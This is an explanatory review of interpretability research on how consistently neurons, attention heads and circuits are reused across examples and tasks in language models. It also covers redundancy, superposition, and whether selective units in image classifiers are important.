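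We would expect a collection of narrow rules to produce low reuse. A neuron that favours sums between 150 and 180 would be relevant to only 13% of additions of two random two-digit numbers. The neuron in Llama 3.1 that matters when a sum ends in 7 would be relevant to about 10%. Neither could appear in half of the examples, however reliably it worked. For Addition, narrow rules are the best-supported explanation of the 4% reuse in Gemma 2 2B, although nobody has checked that model's neurons for them.

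Units larger than neurons can also vary within a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, found a circuit of connections between components for each version, and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

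Averaging over examples can hide differences between the circuits a model uses for different tasks. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with box questions, the standard method returned a single circuit that did well on both, although the circuit for each separate task did badly on the other task's examples. A circuit that reproduces a model's answers on a whole dataset may therefore combine several mechanisms.

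### Different lists for the same computation

Two circuits can also contain different connections but work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They kept the task the same and varied only whether it used tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance in every model except the smallest.

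To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the two rules. Running one example's circuit on another example can therefore show whether the two examples use different mechanisms or only different units. Measuring reuse only compares lists of units, so it can't show which is true of the neurons in Li and Subramani's study.

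Redundancy is one reason different lists of neurons can do the same job. If 20 neurons carry the same signal and any five are enough, two circuits may work equally well without sharing any neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example of redundancy in a model whose units compute explicit logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words, but ablating it barely changed the model's predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

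Superposition explains why the same components matter for many tasks better than it explains why neurons vary within a task. An MLP block that stores thousands of features will be important for many tasks, even if each task uses different features. If superposition were also the main reason that neurons vary, SAE latents should recur much more often than neurons, since SAEs are meant to separate the overlapping features. The latents did so only for Addition. This counts against superposition as the main cause, but not decisively, because the SAEs failed to capture up to 53% of the variance in a layer's activations.

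The shared components may also be a sign of general ability. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads, in layer 15, puts a large share of its attention on the digits in Addition and on the names in IOI. Almost any task would benefit from finding the relevant words in a prompt, so it makes sense for a model to have one mechanism for this. But high reuse doesn't always go with ability. In OLMo 2 1B, components were most consistent very early in training, when the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks, and less consistent later.

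### Selective neurons and important neurons

Before researchers traced circuits, they often looked for important neurons by looking for selective ones. A unit that responds to cats and nothing else seems likely to be needed for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured selectivity as

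$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between units' selectivity and importance was 0.095. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They had measured selectivity for whole classes, however, and noted that units selective for smaller features,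 such as fur or wheels, might behave differently.

Later work partly defended the importance of individual units by showing that a unit can matter for one class and still look unimportant on average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at the class most harmed by each ablation instead of overall accuracy. Removing a single unit harmed that class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. The French neuron in Pythia showed a similar contrast between French and other text.

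Ablation has another limit, whichever measure is used. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that it tests what a trained network relies on, not whether the network had to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases did better without them. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

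### Choosing the unit of explanation

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as the neuron or the attention head, as a hypothesis. They write that researchers instead tend to pick a unit at the start and, when their method gives promising results there, assume that what they are studying is organised at that level. The evidence they cite on individual neurons is mixed. In the prefrontal cortex, other researchers could still read out information about a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. But in 2020 Bau and colleagues found interpretable units in image networks, and changing these units affected the networks' behaviour.

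They advise testing the levels next to the chosen one. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information without it, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. The right unit also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. In Li and Subramani's experiment, components are a reasonable unit for studying what nearly every task needs, and neurons are better for studying what sets Addition apart.

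Neither worked for explaining how a model picks the name in an IOI sentence, because the units that recur are not the ones that determine the name. Hu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the stable part may be at a higher level, citing studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Li and Subramani similarly raise the possibility of defining a circuit as something that varies with the input instead of as one fixed list of units. For IOI, such an explanation would have to predict which units will matter for a new pair of names.
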